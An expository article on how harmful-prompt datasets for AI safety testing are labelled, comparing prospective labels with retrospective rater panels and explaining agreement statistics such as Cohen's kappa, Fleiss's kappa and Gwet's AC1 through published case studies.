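# Retrospective panel labelling of harmful prompts and its reliability compared with prospective labelling

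## What is a retrospective panel label?

A retrospective panel label is a judgement that a prompt, a written request to a language model, is harmful or harmless, made by several raters who read the prompt later in an archive. Whoever specified, wrote or received the prompt assigns a prospective label at that time, before anyone could know what would come of it. Developers and auditors use labelled prompts to test whether a model declines harmful requests and helps with harmless ones, so the test depends on the labels.

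An evaluator who has both retrospective and prospective labels will find prompts on which they conflict, and must decide which to trust. The evidence for deciding is patchy. No controlled experiment appears to have varied only the time of labelling. A few studies in which people relabelled stored prompts provide direct evidence, but other things changed besides the date. Much of the remaining evidence comes from medicine, law and psychology, where researchers have long studied how people judge past events.

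### One prompt, four labels

Suppose the same request, asking which household cleaning products give off a dangerous gas when mixed, appears in four places. A benchmark designer writes it as an innocent safety question with alarming words in it, and labels it harmless. A tester whose job is to attack a model writes it as the first step towards a recipe for poisoning someone, and labels it harmful. A moderator at an AI company sees it in a real user's conversation, after three messages about a bathroom that smells of chlorine, and labels it harmless because the company's policy permits household safety advice. Two years later, five raters read the request on its own and judge whether a reply could help someone to hurt people. Three say yes, so the panel's label is harmful.

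Nobody in this story was careless. Each person gave a defensible answer to the question in front of them, on the information they had.

The designer's label, or design label, comes from the specification that the prompt had to meet. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of each of 115 tasks, where a dual-use request has both a plausible innocent purpose and a plausible harmful one. Each prompt was labelled according to the version it was meant to be. The model often made the dual-use prompts too malicious or too benign, so a second model classified the intent of every prompt, the first model rewrote the failures, and the team discarded the sets that failed again. Four people then checked the remaining prompts. They accepted the stated intent in 97.8% of their answers on dual-use prompts and in all their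 answers on benign and malicious ones. However, they could already see the label they were judging, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes a similar check of safety labels in 11 languages, counts such answers as endorsement, not as proof of accuracy.

An author label comes from the person who wrote the prompt, at the time of writing or directly after the exchange. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected similar labels in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their 324 crowdworkers wrote a short description of each planned attack on a model before starting it. Afterwards, they rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the model say something bad. A writer knows the purpose of a prompt better than anyone else, but these ratings measure the success of the attack rather than the harmfulness of the prompt, and the team deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

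An arrival label is a moderator's or reviewer's judgement of a real user's prompt, made as the prompt comes in. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, a documentation page for its hosted models, describes one such process. Authorised employees may review prompts that an automatic classifier has flagged, or that belong to a pattern of possible abuse, and confirm or correct the classification under written policies. Human labels of this sort cover only a selected part of traffic, because reviewers never see prompts that automated systems haven't flagged as suspicious.

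*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to retrospective panel labelling of prompts. In October 2025, six university students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a 2024 safety dataset. The students worked blind, seeing only the raw prompt and not the original label or each other's answers. The word "panel" fits loosely, since only 225 of the 1,275 prompts got labels from more than one person.

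None of this vocabulary is standard. Papers refer to prompt labels, gold labels or consensus labels, and even "safety" has more than one meaning. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) identifies at least three senses of "AI safety" in the dataset literature: the detection of hateful, sexual or similar content, resistance to tricks that make a model produce what it should refuse, and the conduct of models that operate tools. For each dataset, a reader has to find out who assigned the label, when, and what question the label answers.

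### What changes with the delay

In the study by Ferrao and colleagues, 27.5% of the prompts changed from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe when they were relabelled. The passage of time is only one possible cause, because late labelling also tends to change who labels the prompts, what information they have and what question they are asked.

The labeller certainly changed in this case. The original labels seem to have come from automated labellers, and the new ones came from students with coursework in language processing. The question probably changed as well, because the students had to rate harm on a four-point scale, which the team later reduced to two levels, and write one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain. The prompts were also hard. The team had trained a set of classifiers and kept only the prompts to which these gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65,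 so the 27.5% figure does not estimate how many ordinary prompts would change label.

Delay can leave raters with less information or give them more. Raters who read a single sentence from an archive lack the surrounding conversation, the account's history and the writer's stated plan. They may also know things that nobody knew at the start, such as what the user went on to do, which can make the harm look more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias). An experiment to isolate the effect of delay would need the same people to answer the same question about the same material on two dates, far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answers.

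The wording of the question can affect the label even when everything else stays the same. According to a letter from OpenAI to a Canadian minister, an automated system detected the ChatGPT account of the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge tragedy in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke the usage policies and whether it warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI found a breach and banned the account, but based on what it could see at the time, it did not find the credible and imminent planning that its threshold for a referral required. A dataset that allowed only a single label, harmful or harmless, could not have recorded both answers.

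### Four meanings of "harmful"

A label may describe a prompt's content, meaning its subject and wording. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) defines a prompt as unsafe if it is of high severity in a listed category, such as self-harm information or violence and hate. News, statistics and resources for victims count as low severity. Raters can apply a rule like this with little guessing about the writer.

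A label may instead describe the writer's intent, and the prompt's wording can then be misleading. Ferrao and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a seasoned sharpshooter in a lawless future for techniques to hit targets. The prompt is about the video game PUBG, and its annotation reads "Completely Safe". A short, mild-looking request for an insult about someone's hairy back was labelled completely harmful.

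The third possibility is that the label records a breach of a stated policy, and such a label means little without the policy. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had one language model apply several published definitions of the same category to the same 392 conversations. For hate speech, the labels differed between definitions on only 3 to 20 per 1,000 conversations. For non-violent crime, a category that can range from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, the labels from any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. The same model applied every definition, so these differences come mostly from the written definitions. The conversations came from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark that, as Berlin and Swanda point out, names its categories without giving them operational boundaries.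 They also distinguish intent from content. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows clear intent to harass even if the model refuses. The operator of a consumer chatbot may not count the request as a violation, while a company's security team may want a record of every attempt.

Finally, "harmful" can refer to a prompt's likely consequence. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven language models and recorded whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Of these prompts, 53% carried a malicious label, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the models. These figures overstate the gap between harmful prompts and harmful responses, because 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious came from two collections in which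 the label means prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions that need not aim at anything harmful. The results still show that the outcome depends heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response, 159 did so from exactly one model and 18 from all seven. A label for consequence therefore applies to a prompt and a model together, and it can go out of date with the next model. A harmful response also may not cause harm in the world.

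Labelling instructions often combine these meanings. Under the codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which has a single category for malicious requests, annotators weigh both the likely intent and the potential consequences. Two annotators can follow it conscientiously and still disagree, one because the writer seems innocent and the other because the answer would be dangerous if misused. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in labelling indirect expressions of self-harm. They argue that one label would conflate uncertainty about what a person means with disagreement about how to respond, so they record intent, communicative function and recommended response separately.

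In the cleaning-products request, the tester recorded an intent, the moderator applied a policy and the panel estimated a consequence. These are judgements about different things, so anyone comparing the early and late labels would be wrong to attribute the difference to the two-year gap.

### What the labels are for

Evaluators use the labels in two kinds of test. In the first, they send the prompts to a language model and count how often it refuses the harmful ones and how often it answers the harmless ones. They need both counts because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Two labels are too coarse for this test because neither "harmful" nor "harmless" describes a dual-use request well. Uppaal and colleagues want a model to give full help with benign requests and limited help with dual-use ones.

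The other use is to test a safety classifier, a program that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, often as a filter in front of a model. The evaluator compares its output with the reference label, the label that the evaluation treats as correct. Three figures are common:

- Recall is the share of the harmful prompts that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of the flagged prompts that are harmful.
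- The false positive rate is the share of the harmless prompts that the classifier flags by mistake.

A classifier's recall can be high while its precision is very low. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 6,998 pairs of a prompt and a response, of which 3.56%, or about 249, were harmful. With the prompt alone as input, its recall was 0.731, so it caught about 182 of the harmful pairs. Its precision was 0.052, so it flagged about 3,500 pairs in total, which implies a false positive rate of about 49%.

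The classifier was judging prompts, while the reference label recorded whether a particular model had given a harmful response. Flagging a prompt that asks for something terrible therefore counts as a false positive if the model refused, although most people would call the prompt harmful. A buyer who saw these numbers might reject the product. After the team trained the classifier on its own labels and let it read the response as well, precision rose to 0.749 and recall to 0.876. All these figures assume that the reference label is correct, and mistakes in it can make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

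### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far a label captures the property it should. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, illustrates the difference with a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen would miss the deadline. If five reviewers all used a rubric that omits deadlines, they would agree with each other but would all be wrong to pass the answer.

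*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article in a medical journal, distinguishes two measures of reliability: interobserver agreement (whether a clinician's diagnosis matches a colleague's) and intraobserver agreement (whether the same clinician would reach the same diagnosis again). Panels of raters normally yield figures only for interobserver agreement. A single prompt author or moderator yields neither, unless someone arranges for a second label. The lack of a second label doesn't make the first one worse, but it leaves unknown how much label noise the first one contains, meaning variation or error that does not come from the property of interest.

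Design labels are almost perfectly repeatable because anyone who looks up the specification again will get the same answer, but they may still be invalid if the finished prompt reads differently from what the designer intended.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of prompts on which two raters agree. It flatters them when most prompts are of one kind. If two people each call 95% of prompts harmful at random, without reading any, they will agree about 90% of the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters, corrects for this:

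kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their overall label rates stayed the same but their labels were unrelated.

| | Mostly harmful | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 92 | 46 |
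| Both raters say harmless | 1 | 47 |
| Only rater A says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 91.4% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.86 |

The raters disagree on seven prompts in each collection, so their observed agreement is 0.93 in both. In the mostly harmful collection, rater A calls 96 prompts harmful and rater B calls 95 harmful. Chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.95 for the harmful label plus 0.04 × 0.05 for the harmless label, or 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19. In the balanced collection, they call 50 and 49 prompts harmful, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.43 / 0.50, or 0.86.

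Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and usually cite Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described it in 1990. The University at Buffalo's teaching page *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing the categories when researchers can choose the material for a reliability study.

Milder versions appear in real safety data. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two annotators judged 500 prompts and agreed on the harmfulness of 94.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.820. Mishra and colleagues had two human annotators label 1,050 responses, and they agreed on 92.57%, but their kappa was only 0.664. Most of the gap in kappa comes from the different shares of harmful items in the two sets. About four-fifths of the *SalamahBench* prompts were harmful, which puts chance agreement near 69%. In the second set, one annotator called 15% of the responses harmful and the other 10%,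 which puts chance agreement at about 78%.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) report an extreme case in which five language models sorted requests for malicious code by whether they asked for working software or for knowledge. In four of the eight source collections, more than 99% of the prompts fell into the software category. Average agreement between pairs of models in those four collections ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%, but kappa was near zero or slightly negative.

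Panels usually have more than two members, and *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* describes several coefficients that extend chance-corrected agreement to larger panels. Fleiss's kappa handles any fixed number of ratings per item and computes chance agreement from the pooled label rates. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), six raters reached a kappa of 0.46 on an attribute called "specific method" and 0.30 on one called "knowledge framing". Agreement depended on the question even with the same panel, although some of the difference could again come from how common each attribute was.

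Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing ratings and graded scales. On a graded scale, it can count a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller than one between the extremes. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.632 on the harmfulness of prompts and between 0.43 and 0.56 on the dimensions of severity.

Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's chance-agreement term with one that shrinks as the labels become lopsided. For two categories, the new term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of harmful labels. In the mostly harmful collection, q is 0.955 and AC1 is 0.92. In the balanced collection, AC1 is 0.86, the same as kappa. Uppaal and colleagues use AC1 for their human check, where nearly every answer was yes and kappa would have been nearly useless.

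A low kappa can reflect real disagreement about the rarer label, which a high AC1 can hide. Of the eight prompts that at least one rater called harmless in the mostly harmful collection, the raters agreed on only one, so someone using that collection to measure over-refusal would have a single agreed harmless prompt. The counts that Mishra and colleagues publish show a similar problem. At least one of the two humans called 171 responses harmful, but both did so for only 93 of them (54%), even though the headline agreement was over 92%. Readers can see this from raw counts for each combination of labels, but not from any single coefficient.

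## How does a panel label past prompts?

To label old prompts with a panel, a team chooses the prompts, prepares the text and the instructions, collects ratings, settles disagreements and publishes the result. Teams have done these steps in quite different ways, and some differences are large enough to change the labels.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled requests that real users had typed into Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) paid crowdworkers to label WildGuardTest, a test set of prompts generated by language models. In June 2026, Ferrao and colleagues published their relabelling of prompts from WildGuardMix, the larger collection that includes WildGuardTest. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five language models instead of human raters.

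| Collection | Prompts | Raters | Ratings per prompt | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166, partly labelled by machine | 4 of the researchers | 2, after a shared trial | 96.11% on 720 trial prompts |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725, with responses | Screened crowdworkers | 3 | Kappa 0.55 |
| WildGuardMix relabelling | 1,275 | 6 students | 1 for most, more for 225 | Kappa 0.55 |
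| Malicious-code bank, first version | 3,133 | 5 language models | 5 | Kappa 0.876 on 2,488 prompts |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank the panels. The ToxicChat figure is raw agreement, and only 7.22% of the trial prompts were toxic. If the figure is an average over pairs of raters who each labelled about that share toxic, they would agree 86.6% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.71. The students judged prompts that classifiers found hard, so their 0.55 may reflect more careful work than the same value for WildGuardTest. The language models answered a narrower question that doesn't mention harm.

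### Choosing the pool

Prompts can come from user logs, from traffic that a filter has already flagged, or from published collections. Published collections are the easiest to obtain. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that very few contain natural conversations between users and language models. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from earlier datasets. A panel that relabels prompts from these collections is mostly judging text written for tests, so its labels may be a poor guide to what users type.

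Logs avoid that problem but contain few harmful prompts. Lin and colleagues drew a random sample of conversations that users had with Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. About 7% of the opening messages were toxic, their term for offensive, hateful and otherwise undesired content. At that rate, a panel has to read about 7,000 prompts to find 500 toxic ones. Starting with prompts that a filter has flagged saves most of this work, but the raters then never see the harmful prompts that the filter missed.

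The ToxicChat results give an idea of how many toxic prompts a filter can miss. OpenAI's moderation tool, as it was in 2023, flagged 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and 84.3% of its flags were correct. If a platform with this filter received 1,000 toxic prompts and sent only flagged traffic to a panel, the panel would get 117 of the toxic prompts and about 22 harmless ones. Even if it labelled all 139 perfectly, it could work out the filter's precision but not its recall (117 out of 1,000), because the flagged prompts don't show how many toxic prompts the filter missed.

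The prompts a detector misses can also be of a different type from those it flags. Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts but only 1.2% of the jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Raters who worked from its flags would rarely see a jailbreak, and their instructions would probably not cover jailbreaks. To find out what the detector misses, a team also has to give its raters a random sample of unflagged prompts.

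Lin and colleagues used a milder version of this shortcut themselves. They had Perspective API score their first 7,599 prompts and counted the 4,668 that fell below a very low threshold as non-toxic without reading them. On the trial data, this rule would have missed one toxic prompt in 48, which they considered acceptable because it saved about 60% of the work. However, they tested the detectors, including Perspective, only on prompts that people had read, so the test excluded any toxic prompt that Perspective had scored below the threshold.

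The way a team samples prompts from the pool affects how hard they are to label. In the relabelling by Ferrao and colleagues, the original dataset listed 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning that their wording disguises what the user wants. Even skilled raters will disagree about such a sample more often than about ordinary user prompts.

### Preparing the text

Removing duplicates changes what the labels can measure. If 500 users paste the same jailbreak into a chatbot, a pool without duplicates contains it once, and a wrong label on it counts once. Such a pool suits a test of how a classifier handles varied wording, but not an estimate of how much harmful traffic a service receives. Teams also have to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. Young and Moody removed exact copies within each source, but kept three in the release to preserve the original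 benchmark's numbering. Exact matching also leaves paraphrases in place.

Logs contain personal data, which limits who may read them. Lin and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses with placeholders, but they could not be sure they had caught everything. They therefore labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, so the labels reflect their own judgement. Masking can also affect how a prompt is labelled. A request to find out where a particular woman lives may look like a routine query once a placeholder has replaced her name.

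The amount of context matters most for ambiguous prompts. Lin and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation, while the students saw only the prompt. Rao and colleagues showed raters the model's response next to the prompt because the same people had to label both. They instructed the raters not to let the response affect their answer about the prompt, but people may find that hard. A rater who sees a refusal learns that another system treated the request as harmful, and a page of fraud instructions makes a vague request look worse. Showing the response only after the rater has committed to an answer about the prompt would remove the problem.

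### Fixing the instructions

Raters need a written policy, and its examples can matter as much as its definitions. Under the WildGuardTest instructions, raters judged whether the "core request" was harmful and therefore should not be answered. The harmful categories were hateful or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy violations, and anything else harmful by common sense. In one worked example, a self-described history enthusiast asks how explosive devices work and wants the answer in coded language, with "harmless pressure vessel" in place of "bomb". The instructions classify this request as not harmful. Many readers would have called it harmful, and a rater who has studied the example will probably be more lenient with similar requests.

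The answers available to judges also affect how often they agree. Young and Moody first tried four categories, including "mixed" and "unclear", but their judges agreed less, mostly because of prompts that some judges called mixed. They settled on two categories, partly because the question they cared about had only two answers. Agreement rose, but the judges could no longer express doubt. The students in the relabelling study could express doubt by using two intermediate grades, though the team did not define how uncertain a rater had to be to use them.

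Instructions tend to change once raters start work. Lin and colleagues noticed the jailbreaks only during the first round of labelling and added a separate label for them. Ferrao and colleagues had all six students label the same 30 prompts before finalising the guidelines. If a team edits the policy midway and doesn't record the version, nobody can later tell whether two batches differ because of the prompts or because of the edit. Young and Moody published a checksum for their instructions, a short code calculated from the text that changes if any character is altered, so anyone who repeats the exercise can check that they are using the same wording.

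### Raters, blinding and checks

Rao and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks. Candidates needed at least 200 earlier submissions, an approval rate of 99% or more, and at least 80% agreement with the researchers on a screening task. The screening task excludes people who click at random, but also careful readers who disagree with the researchers. The kappa of 0.55 therefore measures agreement among people selected because they mostly agreed with the researchers, and an unscreened group might well have agreed less.

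Blinding means withholding information that could sway a rater, especially earlier labels, other raters' answers and whatever happened after the user sent the prompt. The students worked blind, so the original WildGuardMix labels could not influence theirs.

The team divided the work less carefully. It split the range of classifier scores into six equal slices and gave one to each student, in the order the prompts appeared in the source. If one student labelled more prompts harmful than another, that student may have been stricter or may have received a slice with more harmful prompts. Random assignment would have separated these two explanations.

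The students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt, including writing a sentence about what the user wanted. They could also mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or if they did not wish to label it. The team dropped 222 of 1,946 labels, mainly for these reasons, and kept 1,724.

After the team reduced the four grades to two, the students agreed with a kappa of 0.55, based on 945 pairs of labels for the 225 prompts with more than one rater. Most disagreements on the original scale were between neighbouring grades. Overall, 27.5% of prompts changed label, with 15.2% moving from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, 18.7% moved from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues take this as a sign that disguised requests fool automated labellers more often than they fool people.

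That may be right, but the students were not very consistent either. If they used both labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed on between a fifth and a quarter of the prompts. They disagreed with the original labels not much more often than that, so another group of students might have reversed many of the changes. Some evidence does favour the students' labels. When the team trained the same classifier on the old and the new labels for the same prompts, its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the new ones on held-out data. The gain is small and comes from one comparison.

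Teams can monitor raters by mixing in check items, prompts that look like the rest but have a settled answer. The accounts of the three human panels do not describe any. Check items with obvious answers show whether a rater is still paying attention. Borderline items, scored against the researchers' own answers, push raters towards the researchers' view, which raises agreement without necessarily making the labels more valid. Repeating a prompt after a few hundred others would test whether a rater is consistent over time, and it needs no correct answer. Ferrao and colleagues instead asked their students to flag repeated prompts for removal.

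### Settling disagreements and releasing the labels

Each rater should finish before seeing anyone else's answers, since agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence of reliability. For the main part of ToxicChat, two of the researchers labelled each prompt, and the team discussed every conflict until it reached agreement. The final labels therefore show no disagreement, and the only reliability figure comes from the trial. In WildGuardTest, the majority of three raters determined each label. Raters could answer "unsure", and the team removed items on which no two raters agreed. Removing contested items makes a test set cleaner and probably easier, so a classifier may score better on it than on the original pool.

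Both teams then used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to look for mistakes. Lin and colleagues used it to search the prompts labelled non-toxic for toxic ones that people had missed, which could only increase the number of toxic labels. Rao and colleagues inspected the items on which GPT-4 and the majority label differed. This check would miss any error that GPT-4 shared with the raters, and any correction would move the labels towards GPT-4's answers. That could favour GPT-4 in the team's later comparison with other classifiers, which used the same test set. GPT-4's task also differed slightly from the raters' task. The raters judged whether the core request was harmful, while GPT-4 was used to classify whether an assistant with reasonable policies should answer it.

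The most useful decision when releasing a prompt bank is to publish the individual votes. Young and Moody do this in their second, larger bank, where each record contains all five judges' answers and a summary such as "4/5". A user who distrusts narrow majorities can keep only the unanimous prompts, about 77% of the bank. A single merged label doesn't allow this because it hides which prompts divided the panel.

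### Panels made of language models

The first malicious-code bank contains 3,133 prompts from four public benchmarks. Young and Moody gave each prompt to two models specialised in code (GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3-Coder-Next) and three general ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model answered with one word, CODE if the prompt requested working software or KNOWLEDGE if it requested information. The label was the answer given by at least three of the five models. The results measure how consistently models can apply this distinction, not how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

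All five models agreed on 69.3% of the prompts. The kappa of 0.876 covers only the 2,488 prompts on which every model gave a usable answer, since Gemini 3 Flash failed to give one on 430 prompts and GPT-5.3-Codex on 234. By source, kappa was 0.775 for CySecBench, which has many borderline requests, 0.942 for AdvBench and 1.000 for MalwareBench. The MalwareBench value means little because all five models answered CODE for all 320 prompts, so observed and chance agreement were both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The fourth source, RMCBench, also had a CODE majority on every prompt, and its kappa was −0.001.

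The second bank extends the first to eight sources and 6,675 prompts. Young and Moody kept the instructions and the three-vote rule but changed the panel to openly available or free models, keeping only Qwen3-Coder-Next from the first panel. The new panel relabelled all 3,133 original prompts and gave 94.45% of them the same label. Of the 174 that differed, 98 had no majority in the first bank, according to the second paper, although Young and Moody had originally reported a majority for every prompt. The two panels agreed on 97.62% of the prompts for which both reached a majority.

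Kappa for the larger bank was 0.767. Young and Moody attribute the drop to the harder prompts in the new sources. The judges must account for part of it, because kappa also fell on CySecBench, from 0.775 to 0.664, although the prompts were the same. Without NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, which disagreed with the other judges most often, kappa for the whole bank would have been 0.832.

One judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave no label for 123 prompts. Requests containing these prompts failed on every attempt, while harmless requests went through, so Young and Moody conclude that the hosting provider's content filter blocked them before they reached the model. The other four judges were unanimous on 109 of the prompts and split three to one on 10. They tied on the remaining four, which received no label, though a fifth vote would have broken each tie. The vote counts and worked examples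 show that all four ties involved a refusal, although Young and Moody write in one passage that none did. Each tied prompt was a request for a game or an app that promotes something harmful, such as violence against minority groups.

Of the 123 blocked prompts, 115 came from AdvBench, a collection of bluntly harmful requests, so the missing votes are concentrated among the most explicit material. The reported kappa excludes all 123. Four lost labels hardly matter in a bank of this size, but in a dataset with more prompts of this kind, a filter could prevent much of the panel from voting on the cases that matter most.

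Even with complete votes, agreement among models is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent people. A majority vote corrects errors only when raters make different ones. Suppose five raters each mislabel 10% of prompts. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts, and any two raters will agree on 82%. If all five mislabel the same 10%, the majority will also be wrong on 10%, but the raters will agree on every prompt, so choosing between the two panels by agreement alone would select the less accurate one.

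Language models can make the same errors because their developers train them on overlapping text from the web, sometimes on the output of other models, and often towards similar ideas of what to refuse. The benchmark prompts are also public and may have been in the training data. Young and Moody chose judges from different companies to reduce this risk, citing research by Verga and colleagues in which panels of models from different families did better than a single large judge. But judges from different companies may still make the same errors. The two judges that agreed most in the first bank, with a kappa of 0.942, were Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI.

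In the second panel, four of the five judges agreed closely with each other (pairwise kappas of 0.80 to 0.87) and less with the fifth, Nemotron (0.63 to 0.73). Nemotron may have been the least accurate judge, or it may have avoided a mistake that the other four shared. Only labels from outside the panel could show which, and neither bank has a human baseline. Young and Moody propose one for a later study, in which two people would label 300 prompts.

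Human panels can have the same weakness, since four colleagues who wrote the definition together, or crowdworkers who passed a test of agreement with the researchers, are not fully independent. An individual model can also rate as well as an individual person. Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety correlated at 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. This supports using a model as one member of a panel, but it does not show that five models would make different mistakes from one another.

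## Why do raters disagree about the same prompt?

Adding raters to a panel removes only the part of their error that varies from person to person. Suppose people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and each rating combines the right answer, an error that everyone shares and an error of the rater's own. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error of the panel's average is

√(s² + i²/n)

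where s is the typical size of the shared error, i that of the individual error and n the number of raters. With s at 10 points and i at 20, one rater is typically off by 22 points, five raters by 13 and 25 raters by 11. No panel of any size gets below 10.

The causes of disagreement differ in how far they lead raters to make the same errors. Some prompts may also have no single right answer, and if so, adding raters only gives a more precise measure of how opinion is divided.

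### Slips and unstable opinions

Slips are the easiest cause to deal with, because a majority vote can correct many of them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, and mixed two check questions into each worker's batch. The workers failed 11.6% of the checks. If every failure were an independent slip on a yes-or-no label, the majority of three workers would be wrong 3.7% of the time and the majority of five 1.3%.

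Some of the failures may have been disagreements rather than slips. The team used questions on which most workers in a trial had agreed, for example 13 or 14 out of 15. On those questions, one or two workers in 15 (7% to 13%) had given the "wrong" answer in the trial, which is close to the later failure rate.

Individual raters are also inconsistent, because they change their minds or had no settled view to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and compared the two ratings that each of 100 annotators had given, for a total of 673 comparisons. In three of the pairs, the prompts asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons, but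 more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points more harmful in 7.9% of comparisons.

The team used only seven pairs of prompts and decided which prompts were equivalent, so these percentages may not hold for other prompts. The pattern fits decades of survey research, in which people give different answers to the same political question a few months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that many people have no opinion until asked, and then form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. They acknowledge that inattention is a simpler explanation, but report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

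Adding more raters only partly solves this. A larger panel averages out random variation in opinions, but it doesn't help if technical phrasing makes a request look harmless to most readers, or if inconsistent raters lean towards higher or lower scores. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

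The reversed labels aren't necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly every prompt 95 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency also selects strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the labels. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a team can't screen for it in advance and has to repeat some prompts, preferably in different words, to detect it.

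### Unclear instructions and missing context

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) asked people to rate the harmfulness of eight models' responses on a five-point scale. The lowest grade, "not at all harmful", meant no harm or negative impact, and the next, "mildly harmful", meant a minor, negligible impact. Raters disagreed most often about which of these two grades applied. This is unsurprising, since it is hard to distinguish no impact from a negligible one.

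For the responses of Claude Sonnet 3.5, raters chose exactly the same grade in only 64% of comparisons, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28. Gwet's AC2, a relative of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.96. Near misses matter little to readers who only want to know whether a response was dangerous. However, the team also reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. Its published values roughly match the share of ratings above the lowest grade, so the rate depends on the boundary between the lowest grade and the next, which raters found hardest to place.

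A larger panel would give a more precise estimate of how many people read "mildly harmful" in each way, but only a clearer definition would get them to read it the same way. Showing raters the same prompt again doesn't expose the problem because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who consistently applies a private reading of a criterion will look perfectly reliable.

Layout can also change how people answer. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment on labelling hate speech in which the labels changed significantly depending on whether the classification questions appeared on one screen or two.

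Even a clear policy doesn't help if raters lack the facts to apply it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that drew a sleeping man covered in red paint, as its prompt requested. The raters could read the prompt, and some commented that anyone who couldn't would take the paint for blood. The image still received 28 votes for "violent" and four for "not harmful".

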